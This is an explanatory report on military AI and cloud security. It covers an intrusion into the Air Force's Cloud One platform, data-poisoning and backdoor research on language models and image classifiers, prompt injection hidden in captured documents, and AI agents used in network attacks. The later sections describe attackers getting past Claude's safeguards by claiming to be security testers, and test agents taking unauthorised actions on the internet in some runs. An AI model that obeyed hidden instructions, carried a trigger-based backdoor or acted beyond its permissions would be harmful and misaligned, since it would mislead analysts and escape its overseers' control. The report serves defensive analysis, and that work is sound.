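A flaw in the munitions application would normally expose only munitions records, and an intruder would need another flaw or password to get into the payroll as well. An intruder with full control of the control plane may need neither. Administrators use that layer to create and delete servers, copy their storage, connect networks, issue credentials and decide which events to log. The intruder could copy the munitions system's storage and read the copy elsewhere without logging in to the application, so the application's limits on each user's access would not apply.

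One of Reuters' sources compared the control plane to a universal remote. The source said the hackers could, in theory, have used it to check whether military aircraft were ready to fly or to track shipments of spare parts, but it is unclear whether they did.

An intruder who takes over the control plane can also defeat a zero-trust design, which the Air Force advertised as a feature of Cloud One. Administrators can often change the access rules from there, so the intruder can rewrite a rule and then pass the access check.

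But hackers who reach the control plane may not control everything. An administrator's account may cover only a few applications, or let its owner view settings but not change them. Each of the four commercial clouds has its own control plane, and Reuters' source did not specify whether the hackers had reached one, several, or a layer that the Cloud One team had built on top. Some applications may encrypt their data with keys that the platform's administrators do not hold. How much the hackers could do depends on these details, none of which are public.

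### Months inside the platform

If "early 2026" means January to March, and the discovery came in late October or November, the hackers had about seven to eleven months before anyone noticed. This estimate combines two anonymous accounts, so it could be wrong. The hackers may also have reached the control plane only long after they first entered.

Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until he resigned in 2021, told DefenseScoop that the service "had no way to even track the incident properly". He thought it should detect such intrusions in minutes. Chaillan has criticised the Air Force before for not keeping up the defences he wanted for Cloud One, including continuous monitoring, and he has no known inside information about this breach. But the way the Air Force found the hackers supports him, because an upgrade exposed them and nobody has reported an alarm.

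Detection within minutes is realistic for some actions, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or an attempt to switch off logging. An intruder who moves slowly and uses the same functions as the real administrators is harder to detect that quickly, because the staff who watch the platform would have to know what each administrator was supposed to be doing that day.

Late detection also makes recovery harder. Suppose the hackers got in on 1 February and the Air Force found them on 1 November. If the platform keeps backups for 90 days, the oldest dates from early August, so restoring it might bring back whatever the hackers changed in the first six months. If it keeps logs for six months, those from February to April are gone, along with what was probably the best evidence of how the hackers got in. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants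 the military to concentrate on recovering quickly, but he pointed out that nobody can recover from an attack they have not noticed.

In the 2023 commentary, the Cloud One team claimed a "100% success rate" against 10 million intrusion attempts a year, and its lead engineer repeated the 100% figure in 2024. The claim may have been true both times, but it did not show that the platform was secure. Most of the attempts were probably automated probes that any competent defence would stop, so stopping them is little evidence of how the platform would cope with one skilled team.

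Even taken at face value, the number of attempts is a reason for caution. If each had a one in ten million chance of success, independent of the others, the platform would have only about a 37% chance of getting through a year without a breach, and about a 5% chance of getting through three years. The defenders' success rate also leaves out any breach they don't notice, so for most of 2026 the team could have gone on claiming 100% in good faith while the hackers were already inside.

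### Who is responsible?

Rajic called on Congress to hold the companies that secure military data more accountable. She said the risks "cascade" when the Air Force depends on several suppliers, and that it was unclear how the Pentagon was vetting them. The Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors would not have resolved that uncertainty, because cloud platforms mostly fall outside it.

Her argument is reasonable as a general policy, but nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether a supplier was at fault here. Reuters could not identify the flaw, which could have been in one of the four commercial clouds, in a program the Cloud One team had added, or in a setting that Air Force staff had chosen. If the flaw was already known, investigators also need to find out who should have installed the patch. If nobody knew about it, it would be more useful to ask why monitoring did not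 catch the hackers afterwards.

It is unclear which company was the main contractor at the time of the break-in. Reuters reported that Leidos took over Cloud One from SAIC in 2025. A Leidos spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company took over "in May", under a $454.9 million contract. The DefenseScoop article is from December 2026, so "in May" would normally mean May 2026. If so, SAIC was still in charge when the hackers got in. SAIC also won the $112 million contract to put together CBC2's software, according to Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *ABMS moves forward on cloud-based C2*. One company therefore had a leading role in both the platform and its most sensitive known application for several years. Changing contractors is also risky because the people who know what normal activity looks like may be leaving.

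The Pentagon is also partly responsible, because it was slow to test its clouds. DOT&E had warned years earlier that testing commercial clouds that hold military data with realistic attacks would be "critical", MeriTalk reported. Congress then ordered such tests for clouds with classified data. The first took place only in 2024, on a version of Microsoft's office software for SIPRNet, according to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*. No public document shows whether a red team had ever attacked Cloud One's control plane. Commercial suppliers often restrict such tests because other customers use the same equipment, so the military has to get permission in its contracts.

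### If the radar picture were false

There is no evidence that the hackers altered any radar or munitions data. In the following hypothetical cases, an intruder can change the data in CBC2 or the munitions system.

Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards an air base at 800 kilometres an hour, and a distant radar detects it 200 kilometres away, giving the base 15 minutes' warning. The base's autonomous launcher stays on standby until the network reports a threat, and then needs four minutes to start up. If the intruder deletes the missile from the merged picture, the first warning comes from the base's own radar at 40 kilometres. That leaves three minutes, so the missile arrives before the launcher is ready, even though the launcher and every radar have worked correctly.

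Hundreds of radar feeds do not necessarily protect against tampering. If an intruder falsified one feed, software could flag how it differed from those of neighbouring radars. But an intruder who altered the picture after the software had merged the feeds would bypass that check, and operators would have to look at the original feeds to notice anything wrong.

If the intruder fakes a report of an incoming bomber, the launcher turns its own radar towards the reported position and detects nothing there, so a well-designed weapon would not fire. The false report may still send fighter aircraft in the wrong direction.

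A false label on a real aircraft is more dangerous. If the intruder marks an airliner as a hostile bomber, the launcher's radar will confirm that a large aircraft is where the network reports it, but not that it is a bomber. To catch the error, the launcher would need another way to identify aircraft, such as receiving the identification signals that airliners broadcast. An enemy can imitate those signals, so receiving them would be a weaker reason to trust an aircraft than not receiving them would be to suspect it. A person watching the launcher could ask air traffic controllers, if there was time.

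Tampering with munitions records would usually cause harm more slowly. If an intruder raised a base's recorded missile count from 12 to 40, planners might assign it 20 drones carrying two missiles each, but only six could take off fully armed. The crew would discover the shortage when they opened the store, but replacements might be days away. A false inspection date is harder to spot, because a missile whose rocket motor is overdue for inspection looks the same as any other.

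If all the records disappeared, a base could count its own weapons by hand, but headquarters would need counts from over 200 places before it knew what it could move. An intruder might prefer to read the records without changing them, because a sudden build-up of one type of bomb at one base can reveal a coming attack.

### One platform or many?

Centralising has security benefits. According to Parks, an application that moves to Cloud One can inherit 30% to 40% of its required security package from the platform, and the Air Force expected an upgrade to raise this to as much as 80%. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, the Cloud One team can block attacks at the platform's boundary while application owners prepare their patches. An office that runs its own old server may not learn of the flaw. The worm of 2008 showed that the military managed its computers badly when it could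 not establish how many it had.

The drawback of a shared platform is that one intrusion, or even the response to it, affects everyone who uses it. Suppose each of 150 applications needs a serious security fix once every three months. A one-month freeze on updates would leave about 50 of them with a known flaw, including applications that the intruder never touched. If the same applications ran on separate systems, their owners could keep patching while investigators examined the one that had been breached. But separate systems would probably suffer more breaches, many of which nobody would detect.

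The Air Force has also planned to run Cloud One from several regions so it can keep working if one fails. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but does little against an intruder whose administrator rights apply in every region.

A well-run central platform is probably still the safer choice for payroll and dog records. The breach is a reason to watch Cloud One more closely, but not to move those applications back to scattered servers. The case for centralizing radar and munitions data is weaker, because an error in that data can misdirect a weapon before anyone has time to investigate. The Air Force could keep such data on commercial clouds but give each system its own control plane, administrators and encryption keys. It could also send logs of administrators' actions to a separate store that those administrators cannot change.

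Separating the systems would give up some of the savings that made Cloud One attractive, and each team would need its own skilled staff. The Pentagon could still continue its effort to consolidate its many cloud contracts, since a single contract can pay for several separately controlled systems.

Air defence also needs a fallback that does not run on the cloud. The Air Force intends CBC2 to replace the older hardware at its air defence sectors, which would remove a possible backup. Local screens connected directly to a few nearby radars would show a much smaller area than CBC2 does, but an intruder in the cloud could not alter what they showed.

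## Attacks on the AI model through its training data and sensors

An enemy can attack an AI model even if every computer around it is secure, because the model learns its behaviour from examples. During training, software shows the model many labelled pictures and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its answers match the labels. If some labels are false, the result is a faulty model, even though the software's code contains no error for a technician to find. The finished model then classifies whatever its sensors pick up, and an enemy can paint, cover or imitate the objects those sensors observe.

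Researchers have demonstrated data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training, and adversarial inputs, which mislead the trained model. Nearly all the public evidence comes from laboratories.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Large language models learn mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, but controlling that share becomes impractical as datasets grow. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

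The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they trained a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing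 the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, however. Teaching a model to take a particular harmful action in a particular situation might require more documents, and the researchers did not try it. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

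### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, reached 98.7%.

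The researchers' explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, and training tends to link the German to the task because it is the more prominent feature. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation. They express this in a formula for L, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger does:

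L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the 72% they measured is weak evidence for the formula. But the formula correctly implies that the kind of clean data matters, since the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions.

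This is consistent with the finding that clean text weakened a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues added that text after the backdoor had formed, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed clean data with a poison too weak to form a backdoor by itself. Such a mixture is a problem for anyone who buys training data from several suppliers. An inspector might train a test model on one supplier's batch, find nothing wrong and approve it, but the batch could still create a backdoor once engineers merged it with the others.

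### From text to target recognition

Models that recognise vehicles work differently from those that write text, so the most relevant of these experiments is one in which Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the classifier mistook 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier mistook at most 0.3% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s for 7s.

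The patch fooled the classifier almost every time on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data. Adding the clean data spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never tampered with. If an attacker used only pictures of vans and lorries to teach a military model to associate a painted mark with ambulances, the mark might then also disguise a missile launcher as an ambulance.

The mechanism probably carries over to target recognition, but the digit results do not show that 250 or 500 altered photographs would corrupt a targeting model. The digits are tiny, uniform pictures with the patch always in the same place, while a drone's camera records vehicles from changing angles through dust and shadow.

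Anyone can put up a web page, but an attacker who wants to change the labels on military drone footage has to reach the people or computers that handle it. A contractor that labels pictures for several programmes would be an obvious target. An enemy can also influence the footage without breaking in, because it decides what the drones see. For example, it could paint a white stripe on every launcher it leaves in the open in peacetime. Even if every label is correct, a model trained on that footage may come to rely on the stripe, which the enemy can paint over when war begins.

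### Objects made to fool a model

An attacker creates an adversarial input by looking for a small change to an object that greatly changes the model's output. When DARPA (2019) announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), it cited an altered stop sign. People could still read the sign, but a self-driving car's model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Defences at the time mostly addressed particular attacks that researchers already knew about, and GARD was meant to find more general defences. It also produced the public test tools described in DARPA (2021), including Armory, which lets researchers try a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. A DARPA official called GARD's defences state of the art, but the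 agency's own summary, *GARD*, describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the model and increasingly withstand countermeasures.

Distance makes such attacks harder in the field. Suppose a drone's camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. At 500 metres, a patch one metre wide spans about three pixels, too few to show a detailed pattern. At 50 metres it spans about 33, but by then the drone may already have chosen its target. The pattern also has to work in rain, in low sun and from the side.

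In *SABER*, DARPA says that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the successor to GARD, which developed defences. SABER is building a red team to attack complete autonomous ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. These vehicles could enter service within one to three years, so most are probably not yet in use.

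The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of planning, the red team spends nine months on four exercises against ground vehicles and then does the same with drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The testers get different amounts of information about their targets, which should help settle the old argument about whether red teams know too much. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract that covers physical attacks, hacking and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Kitware, a software company, has a $4 million contract and leads the work on physical attacks.

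Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should continue until at least mid-2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and it may keep the most useful ones secret, since a list of patterns that hide a vehicle from US drones would help an enemy. There is little public evidence of how often an adversarial pattern would work against a military drone in flight.

### Instructions hidden in documents

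Militaries also use language models to read and summarise documents. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a set of commercial AI tools for its 3 million military and civilian staff, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. These assistants are vulnerable to prompt injection. The model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from sentences in the document that are worded like instructions.

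Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise 40 captured documents. One contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to leave out a certain bridge. The analyst gets a fluent summary that doesn't mention the bridge. The enemy only had to leave the document where soldiers would find it, without breaking into any system.

The danger grows when the assistant can act as well as write. A former member of an Israeli military cyber unit told Defense News that an enemy could use hidden instructions to make an assistant delete records or bias decisions, as a recruited insider might. The US Army has a similar worry about the AI agents it wants to defend its networks. An official said that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would leave the service more exposed (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*).

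Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents, according to an announcement by CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency. CyberScoop reported that the guidance warns of instructions embedded in data and recommends short-lived credentials for each agent. It also recommends that a person approve any action with serious consequences, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. The NSA encouraged defence organisations to follow the guidance, which is not binding.

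Requiring approval is sensible for deleting files or sending orders. It does not help the analyst in the example, because no one would be asked to approve leaving a bridge out of a summary. For summaries that affect targeting, someone has to read at least some of the original documents, which uses up part of the time the assistant saved.

### What the defences cost

A military can record where each training example came from and who labelled it, which is known as data provenance. If a supplier later reports a breach, engineers can remove that supplier's examples and retrain the model. Without such records, they might have to discard the whole dataset. The records take work to keep and do not show whether someone has tampered with an example.

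Spot checks are a poor substitute. Suppose 250 of a million pictures are poisoned. An inspector who examines 1,000 at random has a

0.99975^1000 ≈ 0.78, or 78%,

chance of seeing none of them. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspector would have to examine about 12,000, and would still have to recognise the poison. A false label may be obvious, but a stripe on a real launcher is not.

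Signing the finished model takes much less work, and it stops anyone from swapping or altering the file on its way to the drone. But a model poisoned before signing will still pass the check, as SolarWinds' compromised updates did.

Using several kinds of sensors makes deception harder, because paint that fools a camera does not change a vehicle's heat or shape. SABER's ground vehicles combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and its drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider how its attacks affect multiple sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

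The extra sensors add weight and cost, which matters for a drone that flies once. They can also make the drone overlook real targets more often. If each of two sensors independently recognises a real launcher 90% of the time, a drone that attacks only when both agree will recognise it 81% of the time. An enemy can still build a decoy with the right shape and a heater inside.

A red team can test disguises before an enemy uses them. But testers cannot search for every possible trigger, so a backdoor that responds to one unusual mark may go undetected through years of testing. Red teams are also in short supply. The defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*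 (2026).

Human checks are the best protection against the crudest tricks, because a person is unlikely to mistake a marked launcher for an ambulance. But they take time and require a video link or a nearby crew. An enemy can jam the link, and the weapon may have been built to operate without either. A reviewer who sees only the model's label and confidence score adds very little protection.

### What US law requires

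Congress made AI security a legal duty for the Pentagon in the same defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the texts of the two main sections, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises a third section.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
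|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice, risks and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for AI contractors and make it part of the purchasing rules | None, but a progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team to write standards for the testing, performance, security and ethical use of AI models | Team by June 2026, standards by June 2027 |

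Section 1512 lists prompt injection, model tampering and supply-chain attacks among the threats that the policy must address. Only section 1513 names data poisoning, although the Congressional Research Service's summary places it under section 1512. Section 1513 covers training data and model weights as well as code, which is an advance on rules that treat a model like any other software. The most capable systems are to get protection similar to that of national security systems.

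Two features could weaken section 1513. It directs the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives officials who dislike a requirement an argument against it. It also directs the Pentagon to build the framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, whose outside assessments the Pentagon suspended in July 2026. If those assessments remain suspended, a company that labels pictures for a targeting model might be the only one assessing its own data security.

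Neither the policy nor the August report appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the Pentagon has complied. The contractor framework may take years. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out that the certification scheme also began with a defence act, the one for fiscal 2020. The scheme's first requirements entered contracts nearly six years after that act. At the same pace, the AI requirements would arrive in late 2031.

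Lawfare described AI cybersecurity as one of the safety questions on which Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree. A House proposal for the fiscal 2027 act, published by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Reporting would be especially useful for these attacks, because a unit that sees its drones ignore a certain kind of vehicle may blame bad luck unless it hears that other units have seen it too.

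### Would an enemy bother?

An enemy may have easier options than poisoning a model, such as throwing a net over the launcher or stealing a password. None of the breaches described so far needed an attack on a model. Even SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks people have been "overly focused on the model". He told SIGNAL Media that an enemy could also target the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

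Camouflage can fool an AI detector even when the attacker has no copy of the model and no knowledge of machine learning. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a test of an AI camera system that DARPA engineers had trained to detect people. Eight US Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

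The Marines' tricks were also adversarial inputs, since they made a model misinterpret its sensor data, so camouflage and attacks on AI overlap. A human guard would have noticed a moving cardboard box. When nobody is watching, a disguise only has to get past the model, so autonomy makes simple tricks more useful. The engineers could add boxes and somersaults to the training data, but other Marines would find tricks that the new data didn't cover.

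Ordinary hacking has some advantages over poisoning training data. An intruder in the command software can directly change the area a weapon searches, choose when to do it, and often see whether it worked. Someone who poisons training data has to act months or years earlier, guess which data the engineers will use, and hope that the backdoor survives retraining. They may never be able to test the backdoor on the real weapon.

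Poisoning is worthwhile mainly for a patient state that expects to fight a large drone fleet. A backdoor could hide every launcher with the right mark from every drone that uses the model, whereas a camouflage net hides only one launcher. The backdoor would remain after the defenders cancelled the stolen passwords and patched the servers, and it would work on a drone with no data link. A group that breaks into a contractor's network to copy aircraft designs, as Su Bin's partners did, could also change some training labels while it is there.

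Most enemies will probably still choose nets, decoys and stolen passwords first for some years. A military with a limited budget should therefore test its drones against paint and cardboard before it pays for an elaborate search for backdoors. That search makes most sense for a model that thousands of weapons will share.

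## AI models as attackers and defenders of military networks

AI models can also hack networks. A model working as an agent runs a command on a computer, reads the result, decides what to try next, and repeats this for hours without help. By the end of 2026, the best agents could break into well-protected test networks, and the US Army was preparing to let its own agents defend real ones.

### The Zero Energy test

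The clearest measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its hardest test network, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute did not plant a weak route for the models to find, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

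Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes attempts by three OpenAI models to get through the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

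GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 75% would do so in only about 3% of such tests, so Astra's true rate under these conditions is very probably higher than 75%, though it may still sometimes fail.

Besides running known hacking tools, the two Astra models formed theories about how the network might be vulnerable, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its earlier test networks. In April 2026, a model had become the first to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

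The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so although they had no login credentials, they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The institute plans to test the two stages separately next time, starting some runs outside the network and others inside.

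### What a defended military network would change

| Condition | In the test | In a defended military network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Access to some internal systems | Nothing for an outsider, or a stolen login that opens some systems at once |
| Defenders | Automatic controls only | Staff who can cut off an intruder they notice |
| Connection | An open line between the model and the network | Possibly an air gap |
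| Size | Smaller than most company networks, with no cloud or real users | More to search, but also more mistakes to find and people to trick |
| Physical equipment | None | Weapon mounts, radars, and fuel and power systems |

Watchful defenders probably make the largest difference. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of alerting staff, who then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying will get in before being caught only one time in five. If nobody is watching, the attacker can make 100 attempts at $168 each, for a total of $16,800, and has a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once. In practice, red teams have spent weeks inside US weapon systems without anyone noticing, and the intruders in Cloud One may have gone unnoticed for most of a year.

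An air gap makes it hard to use the most capable AI models in an attack. These models run in large data centres, so malware inside the network would need the kind of two-way connection that agent.btz probably lacked on SIPRNet. An attacker could instead put a small model inside the malware and let it work alone, but that model would be much less capable and would need a fairly powerful computer.

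Results from the institute's office network are weak evidence about attacks on physical equipment. In a more relevant earlier test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Real products are also harder to attack than some simulations. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy tasks, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones, according to the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

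### Which models an enemy could use

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got through. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so a spy who keeps rephrasing a refused request may lose access or reveal to the company what he is looking for.

A state can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed such an attack and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. But it was weaker at exploiting difficult flaws. In 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, it never ran arbitrary code, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

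Testing with the safeguards off was therefore a reasonable way to imitate a state attacker, but such an attacker may not have the models the institute tested. The United States and its allies can get the strongest commercial models with fewer refusals, since OpenAI offers such versions to approved security users. How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up and on what other governments have developed in secret.

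### Intrusions run largely by AI

The first well-documented case predates all these models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that hackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the AI did 80–90% of the work, from studying the targets to gathering data for theft.

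The hackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to be security testers. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* still describes the operation as the first publicly documented state-backed campaign with a leading model as its main operator.

The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of how much of the work the AI did, not how important that work was. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Even so, if the AI does 80% of the work, the same staff can run five campaigns instead of one, and at 90% they can run ten. A spy agency that once had to choose between an aircraft manufacturer and its suppliers could then attack them all.

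By late 2026 many more attackers were using such agents. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined software built for red teams with cheap open models. They reportedly used one such program, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

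These attacks were less inventive than the Zero Energy runs. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The agents also tried so many things that defenders could easily detect them, though future versions may be stealthier. For a military, the immediate danger is that agents will quickly find the default passwords and forgotten accounts that red teams have reported for years.

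None of these cases is known to have involved a weapon or a command network. Experts who discussed the Cloud One breach thought the intruders probably hadn't needed AI.

### Stanton's two claims

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton heads both the Pentagon's cyber defence command and the agency that runs its shared networks. At a conference in Washington on 10 September 2026, he said that zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no patch yet, had multiplied "by a factor of ten", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026).

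He did not specify the period in his published remarks, or say whether he was counting flaws found by researchers or flaws used by attackers. The distinction matters because AI has mostly revealed flaws that were already in the software. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A tenfold increase in discoveries is therefore plausible, but it does not imply a tenfold increase in break-ins.

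Stanton's second claim was that AI can chain "seemingly insignificant vulnerabilities" together to achieve a serious effect. Suppose a drone base has three minor flaws. A maintenance page shows staff usernames to anyone on the network, which seems harmless because the names are not secret. An old account for the printing software has a weak password, but that account can only print. The print server can change files in the folder where planners keep their mission files, but only trusted accounts can reach the server. Someone who combines all three flaws can change the area that a drone will search.

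Most organisations score each flaw separately and fix the "critical" ones first. That made sense when few attackers had the time to search for combinations. Suppose a network has 5 critical flaws and 95 minor ones. The number of ways to use three different minor flaws one after another is

95 × 94 × 93 = 830,490.

If only one in 100,000 of these sequences works, the network has about eight that an attacker could use, and fixing all five critical flaws removes none of them. A person would need years to check every sequence, but AI agents can test many at once and learn from each failure.

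The same arithmetic also helps defenders somewhat, because fixing any one flaw breaks every chain that depends on it. If technicians fix half of the minor flaws at random, each three-flaw chain has a one-in-eight chance of surviving, so about one of the eight remains. They can do better by finding and fixing the flaws that several chains share. At the base, giving the print server read-only access to the mission folder would break the chain even if the other two flaws remained.

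Critical flaws should usually come first, since an attacker can exploit them without combining them with others. But a low severity score is a poor reason to leave a flaw unpatched for years, especially on a computer that can reach mission files. Stanton blamed three decades of postponed maintenance and said his staff could no longer put off patches and upgrades. He wants the military to track a network's readiness as it does a tank's or an aircraft's.

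### The Army's defensive agents

In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people, to develop AI agents for its network operations. The team began with a few jobs, such as preparing data, and by October had planned an entire cyber protection team of agents. The agents first practise in an isolated test environment. People check their work and retrain them, then gradually let them operate on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

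Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". Over the summer, however, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. The AI Security Institute found that its own test agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, CyberScoop reported. Eubank plans to loosen the limits on the Army's agents as they improve, but their good record under tight limits is only modest evidence of how they will behave under looser ones.

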